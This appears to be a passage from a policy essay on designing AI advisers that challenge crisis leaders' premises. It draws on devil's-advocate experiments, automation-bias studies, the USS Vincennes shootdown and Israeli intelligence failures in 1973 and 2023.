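Research on human groups gives reason to doubt the value of assigning someone to play devil's advocate. *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared people who sincerely disagreed with a group to people assigned to disagree. The sincere dissenters prompted more and better ideas, even when everyone knew that the assigned advocate held the view being argued. This suggests that the assignment itself weakens the effect. In related work from the same year, Nemeth and colleagues found that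 an assigned advocate led people to think of more arguments for their original position.

Bayes' rule offers one explanation. An advocate that objects to every premise objects to true and false ones equally often, so the mere fact that it has objected tells the leader nothing. The leader should stay at 90% unless the arguments themselves are good. Compare this with the adviser from the earlier example, which challenged 90% of false premises and 10% of true ones. A challenge from that system is nine times likelier if the premise is false. A leader who was 90% sure should drop to 50% on hearing that it objects, before hearing why. (Having heard the reasons, the leader shouldn't count the objection and the reasons as two separate pieces of evidence, since the system objected because of the reasons.)

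A government can test whether the system raises the same objection when nobody has told it to object, and whether it raises no objection when the premise is sound. Software can't be sincere in the way a dissenting minister is, but these tests check for something close enough.

Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, were more hopeful about assigning a machine to dissent. They thought a language model might avoid the weaknesses of people who play devil's advocate, who often argue without conviction and worry that the group will reject them. They recruited 350 people online, who formed 120 groups of two or three. Each group predicted whether each of eight criminal defendants would reoffend within two years.

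For each defendant, the members first made their own predictions. They then saw a prediction from an AI model called RiskComp, discussed the case in a text chat and decided it by majority vote. RiskComp's training data left out Black defendants with relatively few previous crimes. In the experiment, the model was right in 37.5% of such cases, compared with 62.5% of the others.

The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to create four devil's advocates. Two argued against RiskComp's prediction, and the other two argued against the group's initial majority view. Within each pair, one posted three short criticisms at the start and nothing after that, while the other took part in the chat. The interactive version read each message and replied only to those it classified as defending the view it had to oppose. Another 24 groups had no devil's advocate.

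Only the interactive advocate that argued against RiskComp produced a statistically significant improvement in groups' accuracy. The improvement was 0.135 standard deviations, which probably means fewer than seven percentage points, or about half a case out of eight. The result is fragile because the p-value was 0.047, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, and the researchers compared four advocates with the control group, which made a chance finding more likely. The gain also came mainly from cases like those in RiskComp's training data. No advocate reliably stopped groups from following RiskComp when it was wrong.

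The advocates that argued against the majority, which most resemble an adviser disputing a crisis cell's premise, had no clear effect. Chiang and colleagues suggest that the model's arguments were too weak, or that being challenged made people less willing to talk. Discussions were shorter when the interactive advocate opposed the majority than when it opposed RiskComp. Only 40 groups were in these two conditions, so the study could have missed a modest benefit.

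A better model might not solve the problem, because an advocate that has to oppose the majority will do so even when the majority is right. The models of late 2026 are far stronger than GPT-3.5 and would surely argue more persuasively, so in that role they would talk groups out of more mistakes but also out of more correct judgements.

In the chat logs, participants generally answered the advocate's questions, and some remarked that it was making interesting points. The interactive versions also caught misreadings, for example by pointing out that a 21-year-old was not a juvenile. Participants lost patience when the advocate repeated itself, with one group deciding to "let the devil dance by its own", and made fun of it when it asked about facts that weren't in the case files. A crisis cell would probably react the same way to an adviser that kept asking what the submarine's captain intended.

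Groups with the most effective advocate talked the longest, but their members gave the lowest ratings to their own performance and to the information their teammates provided. Suh and colleagues cite a similar result from Buçinca and colleagues, who tested designs that made people think harder before accepting an AI's advice. The designs that best reduced over-reliance were also the least liked. A government that chose an adviser by asking ministers which one they enjoyed using might well choose a less effective one.

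Suh and colleagues nevertheless want language models to act as devil's advocates towards other AI systems. They list seven kinds of instruction, such as presenting rival interpretations, showing what small change in the inputs would reverse a prediction, and asking users to re-examine their own assumptions. They say the instructions still need testing. Their proposal resembles the one design that worked for Chiang and colleagues, in which the devil's advocate challenged a machine's advice. It would fit a crisis in which a targeting system, rather than a minister, had first called the sinking an attack.

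When people hold a premise, the adviser should speak as an assessor and give its own estimate, including when it agrees with the cell. If a government also wants an appointed critic, it should run one separately and label it clearly. Otherwise the ministers won't know whether "this may have been an accident" is an actual estimate or an argument made as an exercise.

### Sounding human

Developers could also try to make a challenge more welcome by giving the adviser a human manner. Chiang and colleagues found that people treated the devil's advocate as a character and responded to it emotionally, although it appeared on screen as a red skull. They felt they were collaborating more with the interactive versions and rated them higher in quality. But groups with an interactive advocate did not differ significantly in accuracy from groups with a non-interactive one.

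In an experiment with 322 Chinese emergency officials, published in *Risk Analysis*, Zhong and Xu varied whether an AI's recommendation matched the officials' own way of reasoning and whether it expressed emotional empathy. A match in reasoning strongly increased adoption, while empathy had a weaker effect of its own. Zhong and Xu argue that officials need a rationale they can defend because they may be held liable if things go wrong.

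This puts a premise challenge at a disadvantage, since its conclusion clashes with what the officials already think. The adviser can still match the way they reason, by starting from their premise and using the kinds of evidence they normally accept. It can also supply the defensible rationale. A head of government who has told allies about an attack will need something to tell them next, and "we are confirming the sensor data before we respond" is easier to say than "our computer disagrees". But the adviser must not match the officials' reasoning so closely that it softens the challenge, which would bring back the sycophancy that the separate premise query was meant to remove.

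A human manner is also unlikely to make up for the system not being human. AMA's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* reports a meta-analysis that found a strong "human superiority effect" in how people respond to advice. That evidence concerns consumers, and it fits poorly with the West Point experiment, which found no significant difference between a human adviser and a machine. Whatever the size of the effect, warmth doesn't help a leader tell a sound challenge from a wrong one, but a phone number for the sensor station does.

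The patrol ship's adviser faces another difficulty because its message lowers the alarm. *Public responses to disaster warnings from government versus AI* found that members of the public trusted government warnings more, but when the two sources disagreed, they tended to follow the graver warning, partly because they expected to regret ignoring it. A head of government may also favour the graver account, imagining a second ship sinking after the adviser had talked the cell out of an attack. The strong message therefore leaves the frigates and the fleet alert in place, so that the leader can take the possibility of an accident seriously without leaving the second ship unprotected.

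## Timing the challenge and building the screen

A challenge can persuade leaders only if they notice it in time, and correct information can stay on a screen throughout a crisis without changing anyone's mind. On 3 July 1988, the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The crew believed a fighter was diving towards them, but the ship's own computers showed that the aircraft had climbed steadily since take-off.

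### Seven minutes on the USS Vincennes

The Vincennes was already fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport used by both civilian flights and Iran's military. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters there, and American intelligence had warned of an attack around the 4 July holiday. The flight also left 27 minutes late, so it didn't match the timetable the ship's crew had on board.

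The Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) compared the crew's testimony with tapes from Aegis, the system that tracked aircraft and controlled the ship's missiles. Distances are in nautical miles.

| Time (GMT) | What Aegis recorded | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 miles away, just after take-off | An operator labelled the aircraft "unknown, assumed enemy" |
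| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet | An operator reported a code used by Iranian F-14s, and another put the label "F-14" on the large screen |
| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The ship told its headquarters it would fire at 20 miles, and an officer called out "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial flight |
| 06:52 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet | The captain held fire |
| 06:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | Soon afterwards, an operator began reporting that the aircraft was descending |
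| 06:54 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet | The captain fired two missiles |

The missiles hit the airliner at 13,500 feet, while it was still climbing. It had sent only a code that airliners use, although military aircraft can send it too. The F-14 code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground. The operator had selected the airliner on his console but had left the equipment that reads the codes aimed at the airport.

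The captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. In that time one of the ship's guns jammed, and the ship turned so sharply that books and equipment fell off the desks. The captain relied on his air-defence officer, who passed on the reports of a descent without checking the altitude on the console in front of him. The officer testified that data to him "doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he had worked with and considered reliable.

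The design of the screens made this mistake easier. The captain and his senior officers followed the battle on four large displays, where operators could label any aircraft with up to 24 characters. The displays could show the crew's conclusion, "F-14", but not the aircraft's altitude in real time, which was the best evidence against it.

The smaller consoles showed altitude, but not whether it was rising or falling. *Machine Failing* (2024) reports that Matt Jaffe, an engineer who worked on Aegis in the 1970s, had argued for an indicator of how fast altitude was changing and ended up screaming at his boss about it. Without that indicator, operators in combat had to compare readings taken at different times, in their heads or on paper.

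The closest thing to a premise challenge was the call of "possible COMAIR". The officer who made it had seen the aircraft slowly climbing, but the investigators' timeline records only those two words, with no supporting evidence. The captain raised his hand to acknowledge the call, and nobody pursued it. On the USS Sides, a frigate 18 miles away, the captain saw the aircraft at 11,000 feet, judged it no threat and turned his attention to another plane.

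### Why the crew reported a descent

Whether a better screen would have helped depends on why the crew thought the aircraft was descending. Navy medical experts suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which people who are sure what is happening unconsciously distort the evidence to fit. If that is right, even a large display of the altitude might not have corrected them. The investigators also considered a simpler explanation, that an operator had read out the shrinking distance to the aircraft and others had taken it for altitude. A clearer display would probably have prevented that mistake.

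A third explanation involves the track numbers Aegis gave to aircraft. *Machine Failing* describes a reconstruction by Kristen Ann Dotterway, a naval officer, in which the airliner's number automatically changed from 4474 to 4131. The old number passed to a US Navy plane landing on an aircraft carrier. Anyone who then asked about 4474 would have received the wrong plane's altitude.

The official investigators ruled out a mix-up of track numbers, but their own timeline gives some support to Dotterway's account. At 06:52, an operator called up track 4474 for five seconds and got an aircraft 110 miles away, flying at 448 knots. The crew later reported the airliner's speed as 445 knots, when it was about 380. The match in speed is hard to dismiss, although one five-second look can't explain every report of a descent.

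Senior officers also disagreed about how much the altitude mattered. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it unlikely that this one fact would have settled the matter, since the aircraft was ignoring warnings and heading for the ship. He still recommended showing "ascending" or "descending" on the large screen.

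The mistaken account persisted after the battle. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe first told the public that the plane had been diving at 7,000 to 9,000 feet.

### Did Aegis identify the airliner?

Writers on military AI often cite the Vincennes as a case of people misjudging a machine's advice, but they disagree about what the advice was. In Kahn and colleagues' account, the crew rejected a correct identification. According to an article from the Stanley Center, a US policy organisation, Aegis mistook the airliner for a fighter and the crew trusted it too much.

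Aegis did not identify types of aircraft, so both accounts are wrong. Crowe wrote in his endorsement of the investigation that Aegis "was never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". It measured position, speed and altitude and recorded the codes, and people decided what the aircraft was. Its data fitted a normal airliner but didn't rule out a fighter.

The case is therefore poor evidence of either algorithm aversion or automation bias. The crew believed their colleagues without checking a number on the display. They neither overruled a machine that had identified the aircraft as an airliner nor obeyed one that had identified it as a fighter. The case shows how a passive display can fail, but not whether an adviser could have changed the captain's mind by announcing that the aircraft had been climbing since take-off.

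### Who should judge first

A US Army War College wargame on 18 July 2025 had a different problem, because the team's first plan came from AI. Wilcox and Metcalf report that the organisers had discouraged the team from using generative AI at the outset, but the players asked the Donovan system for a solution as soon as they were allowed to. Its plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources. The players realised this only 30 minutes into the game, and even then one of them objected, "The machine said it was okay."

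Wilcox and Metcalf say the team nearly lost the game because of the delay. Thirty minutes would be three-quarters of the time the patrol ship's crisis cell has. But Wilcox and Metcalf report no comparison with a team that made its own plan first, and people can also spend half an hour on a bad plan of their own.

Controlled experiments give better evidence that the order matters. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI recognised that ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others got one of three designs meant to make them think first, which the researchers call cognitive forcing functions: answering before seeing the advice, waiting 30 seconds for it, or clicking a button to request it.

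When the AI was wrong, people given immediate advice found the right ingredient only 8% of the time, compared with 27% for people using the three forcing designs and 49% for people with no AI. Making people think first therefore recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to bad advice. Across all the questions, including those where the AI was right, people using the forcing designs were no more accurate than those given immediate advice.

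The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer a wait to a recorded answer. The benefit may depend on the person. People who said they enjoyed hard thinking and people who did not both improved significantly at finding the ingredient, but only the first group improved significantly on the full task, which included choosing the best replacement.

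These designs protect people from a machine's mistakes, but a premise challenge usually has to correct a mistake people have already made. Asking people to judge first could make this harder. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) cites research by Fogliato and colleagues suggesting that experts may pay less attention to advice after working out their own answer. The West Point cadets also answered first, and they often kept their answers when the advice was right.

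A crisis cell will nearly always have a view before the adviser speaks, so the practical choice is whether to record it. Asking each minister for a private estimate in the first few minutes would give the adviser a record of what each one thinks before the group settles on calling the event "the attack". Asking in front of the whole cell would be riskier, because ministers might then defend their estimates to avoid looking weak.

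### What a visible clock does

Swaroop and colleagues tested the order of judgement with and without time pressure. In their second experiment, 316 people played doctors who chose medicines for sick aliens by applying a list of rules to their symptoms. The AI suggested the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Everyone had 20 minutes to treat as many aliens as possible.

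| | Seconds per alien | Followed the AI when its advice was wrong or inferior | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No timer, AI advice first | 76 | 41% | 77% |
| No timer, own answer first | 79 | 36% | 79% |
| No timer, no AI | 86 | n/a | 66% |
| Timer, AI advice first | 41 | 59% | 74% |
| Timer, own answer first | 55 | 44% | 76% |
| Timer, no AI | 44 | n/a | 51% |

With a timer, answering first took 14 seconds longer per alien and made people 15 percentage points less likely to follow poor advice. Without a timer, the two orders did not differ significantly. Accuracy rose by only two points in either case, which could easily be chance. Swaroop and colleagues did not report how often people rejected the best advice, so the experiment doesn't establish whether answering first also made people more stubborn.

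The time pressure in this experiment came entirely from two clocks on the screen. In the timed groups, one counted down the session and the other counted down a recommended 60 seconds per alien. The second clock turned orange and then red, but nothing happened when it ran out. Even so, people who saw the advice first worked almost twice as fast and followed poor advice much more often. A government should therefore be wary of putting a red countdown in front of a crisis cell. One official could instead keep time and tell the group when a decision is due.

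Removing the timer halfway through may not help. In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute sessions with and without timers. After working with a timer, they mostly kept working quickly without one.

When an AI challenges a premise, the time people have to reconsider may matter more than the time they had to form their first view. Swaroop and colleagues describe a study by Cao and colleagues in which people always answered before seeing the AI's advice. Giving people less time to revise their answer usually made them rely on the AI less, while giving them less time for the first answer had no consistent effect. If crisis cells behave the same way, a cell that spends 20 seconds on a challenge will probably keep its premise, whether or not the challenge is sound.

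In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026), 26 players commanded a naval force with one AI adviser for attack and another for defence. They had 30 seconds for each decision and waited up to seven minutes to see the final score. Players changed their strategy more after bad results than after good ones, but they often blamed the wrong adviser. The study had no group without a time limit, so time pressure may not explain these results.

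A crisis cell could make the same mistake if a targeting system reported a submarine and the premise adviser disputed the report. Ministers might remember only that "the AI" had failed, whichever system was wrong. The screen should therefore name the system behind each claim, and the staff should keep a record.

### Six ways to build the challenge into the screen

Designers can choose how hard a challenge is to ignore. The mildest option is just to display it, though users may not look at it. The strongest is a hard stop, which blocks an action until the user meets a condition.

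| Design | Time it takes | How people get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Passive display | None | They don't look at it |
| Interruption | About 5 seconds for a hospital alert, but minutes for a crisis cell | They close it or wave it away |
| Required reason | Probably a few seconds | They pick any reason on the list |
| Recorded first judgement | 14 seconds per puzzle with a timer | They enter a careless answer |
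| Forced delay | 30 seconds in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment | They do something else until it ends |
| Hard stop | Until the user meets the condition | They repeat the order or find another route |

A passive display takes no time, so it suits evidence that the cell should see constantly. The Vincennes case shows that this evidence has to be next to the conclusion it bears on. If the main screen in the patrol ship case has a map marked "submarine attack", the same label should include the current estimate and the strongest evidence against an attack, such as "69%, engine-room fire alarm before silence". A neutral label such as "loss of contact" would be better until the cell knows more.

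An interruption makes people notice the challenge, but doctors dismiss most of the alerts that interrupt them. Buçinca and colleagues cite evidence that advice people didn't ask for can provoke resistance when it contradicts their first idea. A crisis cell could avoid some of this by agreeing beforehand that the chair will ask for the adviser's view at fixed times. The adviser would interrupt only if important evidence arrived between those times.

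People who are required to give a reason can pick a meaningless one, as the Alabama doctors did. A free-text box would be little better for a minister in a hurry. The adviser could instead ask who will check the sensors and by when, because the chair can follow up on a name and a time.

People asked for a first judgement can enter an answer without thinking about it. Buçinca and colleagues excluded 49 of their 260 recruits, who had chosen ingredients that weren't on the plate in more than 55% of the questions. Ministers have much more at stake than paid online participants, but they may resent the form. Asking for a probability and one rival explanation would make a careless answer easier to spot than asking for a probability alone.

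A forced delay would help a crisis cell more before the action than before the advice. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, people had to wait for the advice, which gave them time to think without it. A cell that already believes it faces an attack would gain little from waiting to hear that it may be wrong, but a short delay before a strike would give it time to weigh the challenge. However, even 30 seconds can be too long. On the Vincennes, only 20 to 30 seconds passed between the first report of a descent and the decision to fire.

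The hard stop has the strongest effect on behaviour and the clearest record of harm. Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010), in *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction*, ran a randomised trial at two academic medical centres in Philadelphia. The alert blocked orders that combined the blood thinner warfarin with an antibiotic that can make it dangerously strong. After 57% of these alerts, clinicians did not reorder the drug within ten minutes, compared with 14% in the control group.

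The researchers ended the trial early because the alert had delayed treatment for four patients. Two had waited for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. For these patients, prompt treatment mattered more than the usual advice against combining the drugs.

A hard stop on a military response could do far more damage if a submarine really were preparing to sink a second ship. It would also give software a veto over an elected leader. A hold before a strike should therefore expire at a fixed time, and the leader should be able to lift it sooner by saying so. The hold should never apply to steps that protect other ships, such as moving them away or raising the alert.

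### The patrol ship's 40 minutes

The crisis cell could combine several of these designs in the following sequence, though nobody has tested it and the times are approximate. The fleet commander can immediately send frigates and raise the alert, since neither step requires knowing what happened to the ship.

| Minutes | Crisis cell | AI adviser and staff |
|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | A duty officer lists the known facts without naming a cause | The adviser checks the telemetry and maintenance records |
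| 3–4 | Each member privately enters the chance of an attack and the likeliest other cause | The adviser keeps its own estimate hidden |
| 4–8 | An aide reads the challenge aloud and the cell discusses it | An officer phones the sensor station |
| 8–10 | The cell reviews how to protect the other ships | The sensor station reports |
| 10–11 | Each member enters a second estimate | The adviser shows how far the new evidence should have moved each estimate |
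| 11–30 | The cell compares possible responses | The adviser interrupts only for new evidence that could change the choice |
| 30–32 | If a strike is still an option, the leader hears the best evidence against an attack and answers it | An officer confirms that no important check is still outstanding |
| 32–40 | The leader decides, and officials issue the orders and a public statement | The adviser watches for late evidence |

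Officials wait until after the second estimate to name a cause in public or to allies, so that nobody has to retract the claim if the challenge is sound.

The second estimate shows whether the challenge has changed anyone's mind. A leader who began at 90% should now be at about 18% if the sensors were working, or 69% if they weren't. One who still enters 90% after hearing that the sensors were working may have ignored the evidence, or may know something the adviser doesn't, such as the contents of an intercepted message. The chair should ask which. If there is such a message, the adviser needs to take it into account, and the leader may be right to keep the estimate at 90%.

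The adviser's figures for the alarm and the sensors are estimates, so it should not treat the gap as an error to correct. A leader could reasonably think that working sensors miss more than one torpedo in ten. If they missed half, a blank record would lower the leader's estimate only from 69% to about 53%. A naval officer can dispute the assumption behind the adviser's number if the adviser shows it.

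The two estimates, the discussion and the final check take eight minutes, or a fifth of the cell's time. The phone call adds no time because the meeting continues while the officer makes it. If the challenge takes eight minutes instead of four, the earlier rule for interrupting still gives an expected benefit of about 105 units against a total loss of about 49. The challenge is worth the extra time as long as those rough values are anywhere near right.

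If the sensor station hasn't answered by minute 32, the hold on a strike lapses. The leader can then go ahead, but has to acknowledge that nobody knows whether the sensors were working. The hold has a time limit because otherwise a broken phone line would be enough to block the strike.

With only ten minutes, the cell should drop the second estimate and shorten the discussion, but keep the phone call and the final check before a strike. With less than four minutes, as on the Vincennes, nobody has time to enter estimates. At most, the screen could show the contrary evidence beside the label, such as "F-14? Climbing, 12,000 feet", and an officer could read it aloud before the captain turns the key.

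## Giving the challenge a route to the leader

The patrol ship's timetable assumes that an aide will read the challenge aloud in minute four. In a real government, several people stand between the adviser and the leader, and any of them could delay, soften or drop the message. On 5 October 1973, the day before Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, five of the six senior analysts covering those countries in Israeli military intelligence thought war was certain or highly likely. The ministers and generals who relied on them didn't know this, because the reports they received gave only the official estimate that war was unlikely.

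### Why Israel expected Egypt to wait

Before the 1973 war, Israel's military intelligence directorate, Aman, worked from a theory that Israelis later called "the concept". *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024) describes it as the belief that Egypt would not try to retake the Sinai Peninsula until it had enough air power to support a major ground attack, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. The theory rested on reliable intelligence about Egypt's earlier plans. But in 1972, President Anwar Sadat decided to push Israel into negotiations by fighting a more limited war with the weapons he already had, while Aman continued to assume that Egypt would wait for more aircraft.

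In the spring of 1973, reports indicated that Egypt would attack in mid-May. The defence minister, Moshe Dayan, and the chief of staff, David Elazar, prepared the army for war, although Aman's director, Eli Zeira, disagreed with them. Egypt did not attack, and leaders became more confident in Aman's theory.

They should have become only slightly more confident. Suppose Egypt was certain not to attack in May if it was waiting for aircraft, and 80% likely not to if it was willing to fight without them, since it could choose another month. A quiet May is then only 1.25 times as likely under Aman's theory as under the alternative, so someone who was 90% sure of the theory should have ended up 92% sure.

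By October, there were plenty of warnings. King Hussein of Jordan had warned the prime minister, Golda Meir, in person, and the families of Soviet advisers were leaving Syria. *Whatever Happened to Alternative Views in Intelligence Analysis* (Oren, 2022) reports that the head of naval intelligence noticed unusual movements of Egyptian ships and issued a war warning to the fleet. But Aman alone wrote the national estimate, and it did not change its view.

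Zeira also relied on a set of secret listening devices in Egypt, which he expected to reveal any final preparations for war. By most accounts, he refused to switch them on until a few days before the attack, and then only for a few hours, because using them risked losing them. He denied this. The devices picked up nothing unusual, and Israel's leaders took that as another reason to think Egypt would wait.

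### The reforms after 1973

More than 2,600 Israeli soldiers died in the war. A commission of inquiry under the chief justice, Shimon Agranat, found that Aman had ample information about the coming attack but ignored it because it contradicted the theory. The commission recommended that other agencies write their own assessments, that Aman make criticism part of its work, and that the prime minister appoint an intelligence adviser.

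The post of adviser never became established. Kuperwasser (2007) explains in *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* that the three intelligence agencies opposed it and indicated they would isolate anyone who held it. Prime ministers didn't want a go-between either. An AI adviser could meet the same resistance, and it would depend on those agencies for its data.

Aman has kept its devil's advocate unit, whose officers write papers arguing against the directorate's assessments and examine drastic changes for the worse that nobody else expects. Their papers go directly to Aman's director and to all major decision-makers. Any analyst may also write a "different opinion" memo disputing their own department's conclusions. Kuperwasser, who ran Aman's research division until 2006, says that senior officers do not criticise analysts for writing these memos, but that analysts rarely write them.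 He suggests that the official assessments may already include their views. Analysts may also have doubted that dissent was as safe as their superiors said.

The unit was right on at least one important question before 2023. It argued that Hezbollah had Iranian anti-ship missiles, which naval intelligence denied. In 2006, Hezbollah hit an Israeli ship whose crew had not activated its anti-missile system, according to Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *Devil's Advocacy and Cyber Security*.

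Its influence has varied a great deal. INSS's *Intelligence Supervision*, a review of a 2023 book about the unit, reports that the unit's effectiveness has depended on how much Aman's director trusts its head. Constant confrontation also damages its relations with the analysts it criticises, which makes it harder for the unit to keep up with their discussions. Aman's director wrote in the book's introduction that the directorate had absorbed the lessons of 1973, but Hamas attacked later that year.

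### The warnings before 7 October 2023

On 7 October 2023, Hamas fighters crossed from Gaza into southern Israel and carried out the deadliest attack in the country's history. Israel's leaders had believed that Hamas wanted calm, because calm brought money and work permits into Gaza, and that it couldn't mount a large invasion. According to *Israeli Intelligence Was Caught Off Guard*, the intelligence agencies also assumed they would have early warning if Hamas decided to attack. That assumption made the absence of an alarm seem reassuring, as Zeira's listening devices had.

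Israel already had a copy of a detailed Hamas plan for such an invasion, which Israel called Jericho Wall. Hanauer and Connell collected press accounts of what lower-ranking people reported in the months before the attack and how their superiors responded.

| Source of the warning | What it reported | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sentries watching the border | People with maps were examining the ground by the fence and digging holes, in the end almost constantly | One officer told them these were farmers, and another threatened a sentry with court-martial for talking "nonsense" |
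| A sergeant in Unit 8200, which intercepts communications | Hamas had trained for the Jericho Wall plan and could carry it out | "It sounds imaginary to me" |
| Mid-ranking analysts | Attempts to breach the fence meant that Hamas was willing to escalate | "It's not going to happen" |
| A border study for the army's Gaza Division | Six Hamas battalions were holding weekly drills | The division's intelligence officer concluded that Hamas would keep the peace |

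Most of these warnings stopped at middle ranks. The sergeant sent them by email, which limited who could see them. Two weeks before the attack, the commander of Unit 8200 wrote to the whole unit that the error of 1973 could recur, according to the National Institute for Public Policy (2024). But a former commander told the press that this officer did not know on 7 October about the Jericho Wall plan, which the unit had obtained.

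The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* reports that the unit's head sent all senior military and political decision-makers papers on 21 and 26 September warning that Hamas would soon start a confrontation. He made the same case in a speech on 26 September and to the head of military intelligence the next day. This account comes from a letter he wrote two months after the attack, but he sent the two papers so widely that investigators could easily check it.

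Several more signs appeared on the last night, including Hamas members switching on Israeli SIM cards. Ynet's *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion*, which describes the army's inquiry, reports that senior officials received only part of the information and that some signs seemed reassuring. At 3:30 a.m., about three hours before the attack began, the chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, woke for a briefing and ordered Aman to look at the evidence again without assuming that Hamas wanted calm. Hanauer and Connell call this the first known request by a senior leader for an alternative analysis of Gaza.

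### Why a permanent dissenter was not enough

The devil's advocate could reach Israel's leaders, but he doesn't seem to have used the best evidence. In the published extracts from his letter, he argues that Hamas felt threatened by Israel's talks with Saudi Arabia and by the recovery of its rival, the Palestinian Authority, but he doesn't mention the drills or the captured plan. Hanauer and Connell cite a Channel 12 headline quoting him as having imagined "terrorist attacks and kidnapping attempts", which is well short of an invasion. The sergeant and the sentries had much more specific evidence, but they couldn't get it to anyone who could move troops.

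Hanauer and Connell think working apart from other analysts helped the unit think clearly but also made it easier to ignore. By then, the unit also had only one civilian and a few reservists. The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later Lessons from Israel's October 7 Intelligence Failures* argues that agencies should teach all analysts to question assumptions instead of relying on lone contrarians.

Leaders may also have discounted the warning because it came from people whose job was to object. Assigned dissent tends to persuade less than sincere dissent, and this unit regularly wrote about disasters that never happened. Nobody has published a count of how often its warnings proved wrong, so a minister reading the paper of 21 September had little basis for treating it as special. But a minister who doubted the paper could still have asked Unit 8200 whether it had seen any supporting evidence.

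As far as the published accounts show, four warnings reached senior people in a week, and no one had to explain in writing why they thought the warnings were wrong. If Aman's research division had been required to reply to the devil's advocate, its analysts would at least have had to look for evidence that Hamas was not preparing to fight.

American officials foresaw part of this problem in 1974. *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War* (Marchio, 2023) describes how William Colby, the director of central intelligence, wanted an "automatic challenge" to consensus after his agencies failed to predict the war. His staff spent nearly a year interviewing senior intelligence managers. One manager asked what to do once a devil's advocate had stated another position: "simply ask the policymakers to worry about it?" The staff also concluded that managers most readily accepted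 the designs least likely to change anything.

In February 1975, Colby's deputy Samuel Wilson proposed a compromise in which a senior officer would act as devil's advocate only when a paper was unusually important, clearly controversial, or likely to do serious harm if wrong. Marchio found no sign that Colby decided on it. Controversy is a poor trigger for a premise challenge, since Israel's two worst mistakes occurred when senior officials largely agreed. Potential harm is a better trigger, and it is similar to the interruption rule for the patrol ship.

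### Not hearing, not believing and not wanting to act

The common claim that leaders "ignored" a warning can mean several things. In *Warning about War* (2020), Christoph Meyer, Chiara De Franco and Florian Otto ask what it takes for leaders to listen to a warning, believe it and act on it. They treat warning as persuasion, which depends partly on the relationship between the person warning and the person listening. They dispute the common habit of blaming failures mainly on leaders' closed minds and lack of will.

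In 1973, ministers did not hear that most of the senior analysts expected war. Better wording would not have helped, because the reports left out the analysts' view. Similarly, according to Hanauer and Connell, briefers told Israel's political leaders in the week before the 2023 attack that Hamas was deterred, without mentioning the sentries, Unit 8200's assessments or the captured plan.

The officer who said "It's not going to happen" had heard the warning but didn't believe it. Repeating it, or saying it more loudly, would probably have annoyed him. He needed evidence that he could check and that his own theory couldn't easily explain, such as a comparison of the drills with the steps in the captured plan.

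Leaders can also believe a warning, at least in part, and still not want to act on it. On the night before the attack, Israeli commanders decided not to tell soldiers at the border about the warning signs, because Hamas might notice the reaction and realise its preparations had been detected. That risk was real, and protecting sources is often the right decision. Jervis argued more broadly in *Why Intelligence and Policymakers Clash* (2010) that leaders need confidence and public support to carry out a policy, while intelligence tends to bring them doubts and complications. They therefore become less receptive as they commit to a policy, which is when a challenge to their premise usually arrives.

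Leaders can also act on a challenge without believing it. *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War* (Even, 2019) describes how Elazar put the regular army on high alert on 5 October 1973 and reinforced the front lines, although Zeira had told him that war was extremely unlikely. Even thinks these steps were far from sufficient, but they left Israel better prepared than Zeira's estimate would have justified. Similarly, a crisis cell that rejects the patrol ship's accident message can still phone the sensor station.

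An organisation needs to know which of these failures it has before it chooses a remedy. A direct line to the leader solves only the problem of the leader not hearing the challenge, and the devil's advocate already had such a line in September 2023.

### How advisers influence what a leader decides

Leaders rarely hear a challenge alone, so its effect also depends on who else is in the room. The best evidence comes from the records of 2,685 meetings between US presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. The researchers who assembled the records estimated how hawkish (ready to favour force) each of the 1,134 speakers was. They based these estimates on biographical details such as party and military service, using a Cold War survey of similar people's views.

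In a sample of 258 meetings, about a third of the presidents' contributions sought information or opinions, and 64% of the meetings included some disagreement. In another sample, speakers at the 80th percentile of hawkishness were 72% more likely than those at the 20th to recommend coercion or conflict. Groups with more hawkish advisers also made more aggressive decisions, and this was not just because hawkish presidents had picked hawkish advisers.

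These findings are correlational, biography is a rough guide to a person's opinions, and the records cover only one country. But the findings make it hard to believe that leaders decide by themselves and use advisers only to appear consultative.

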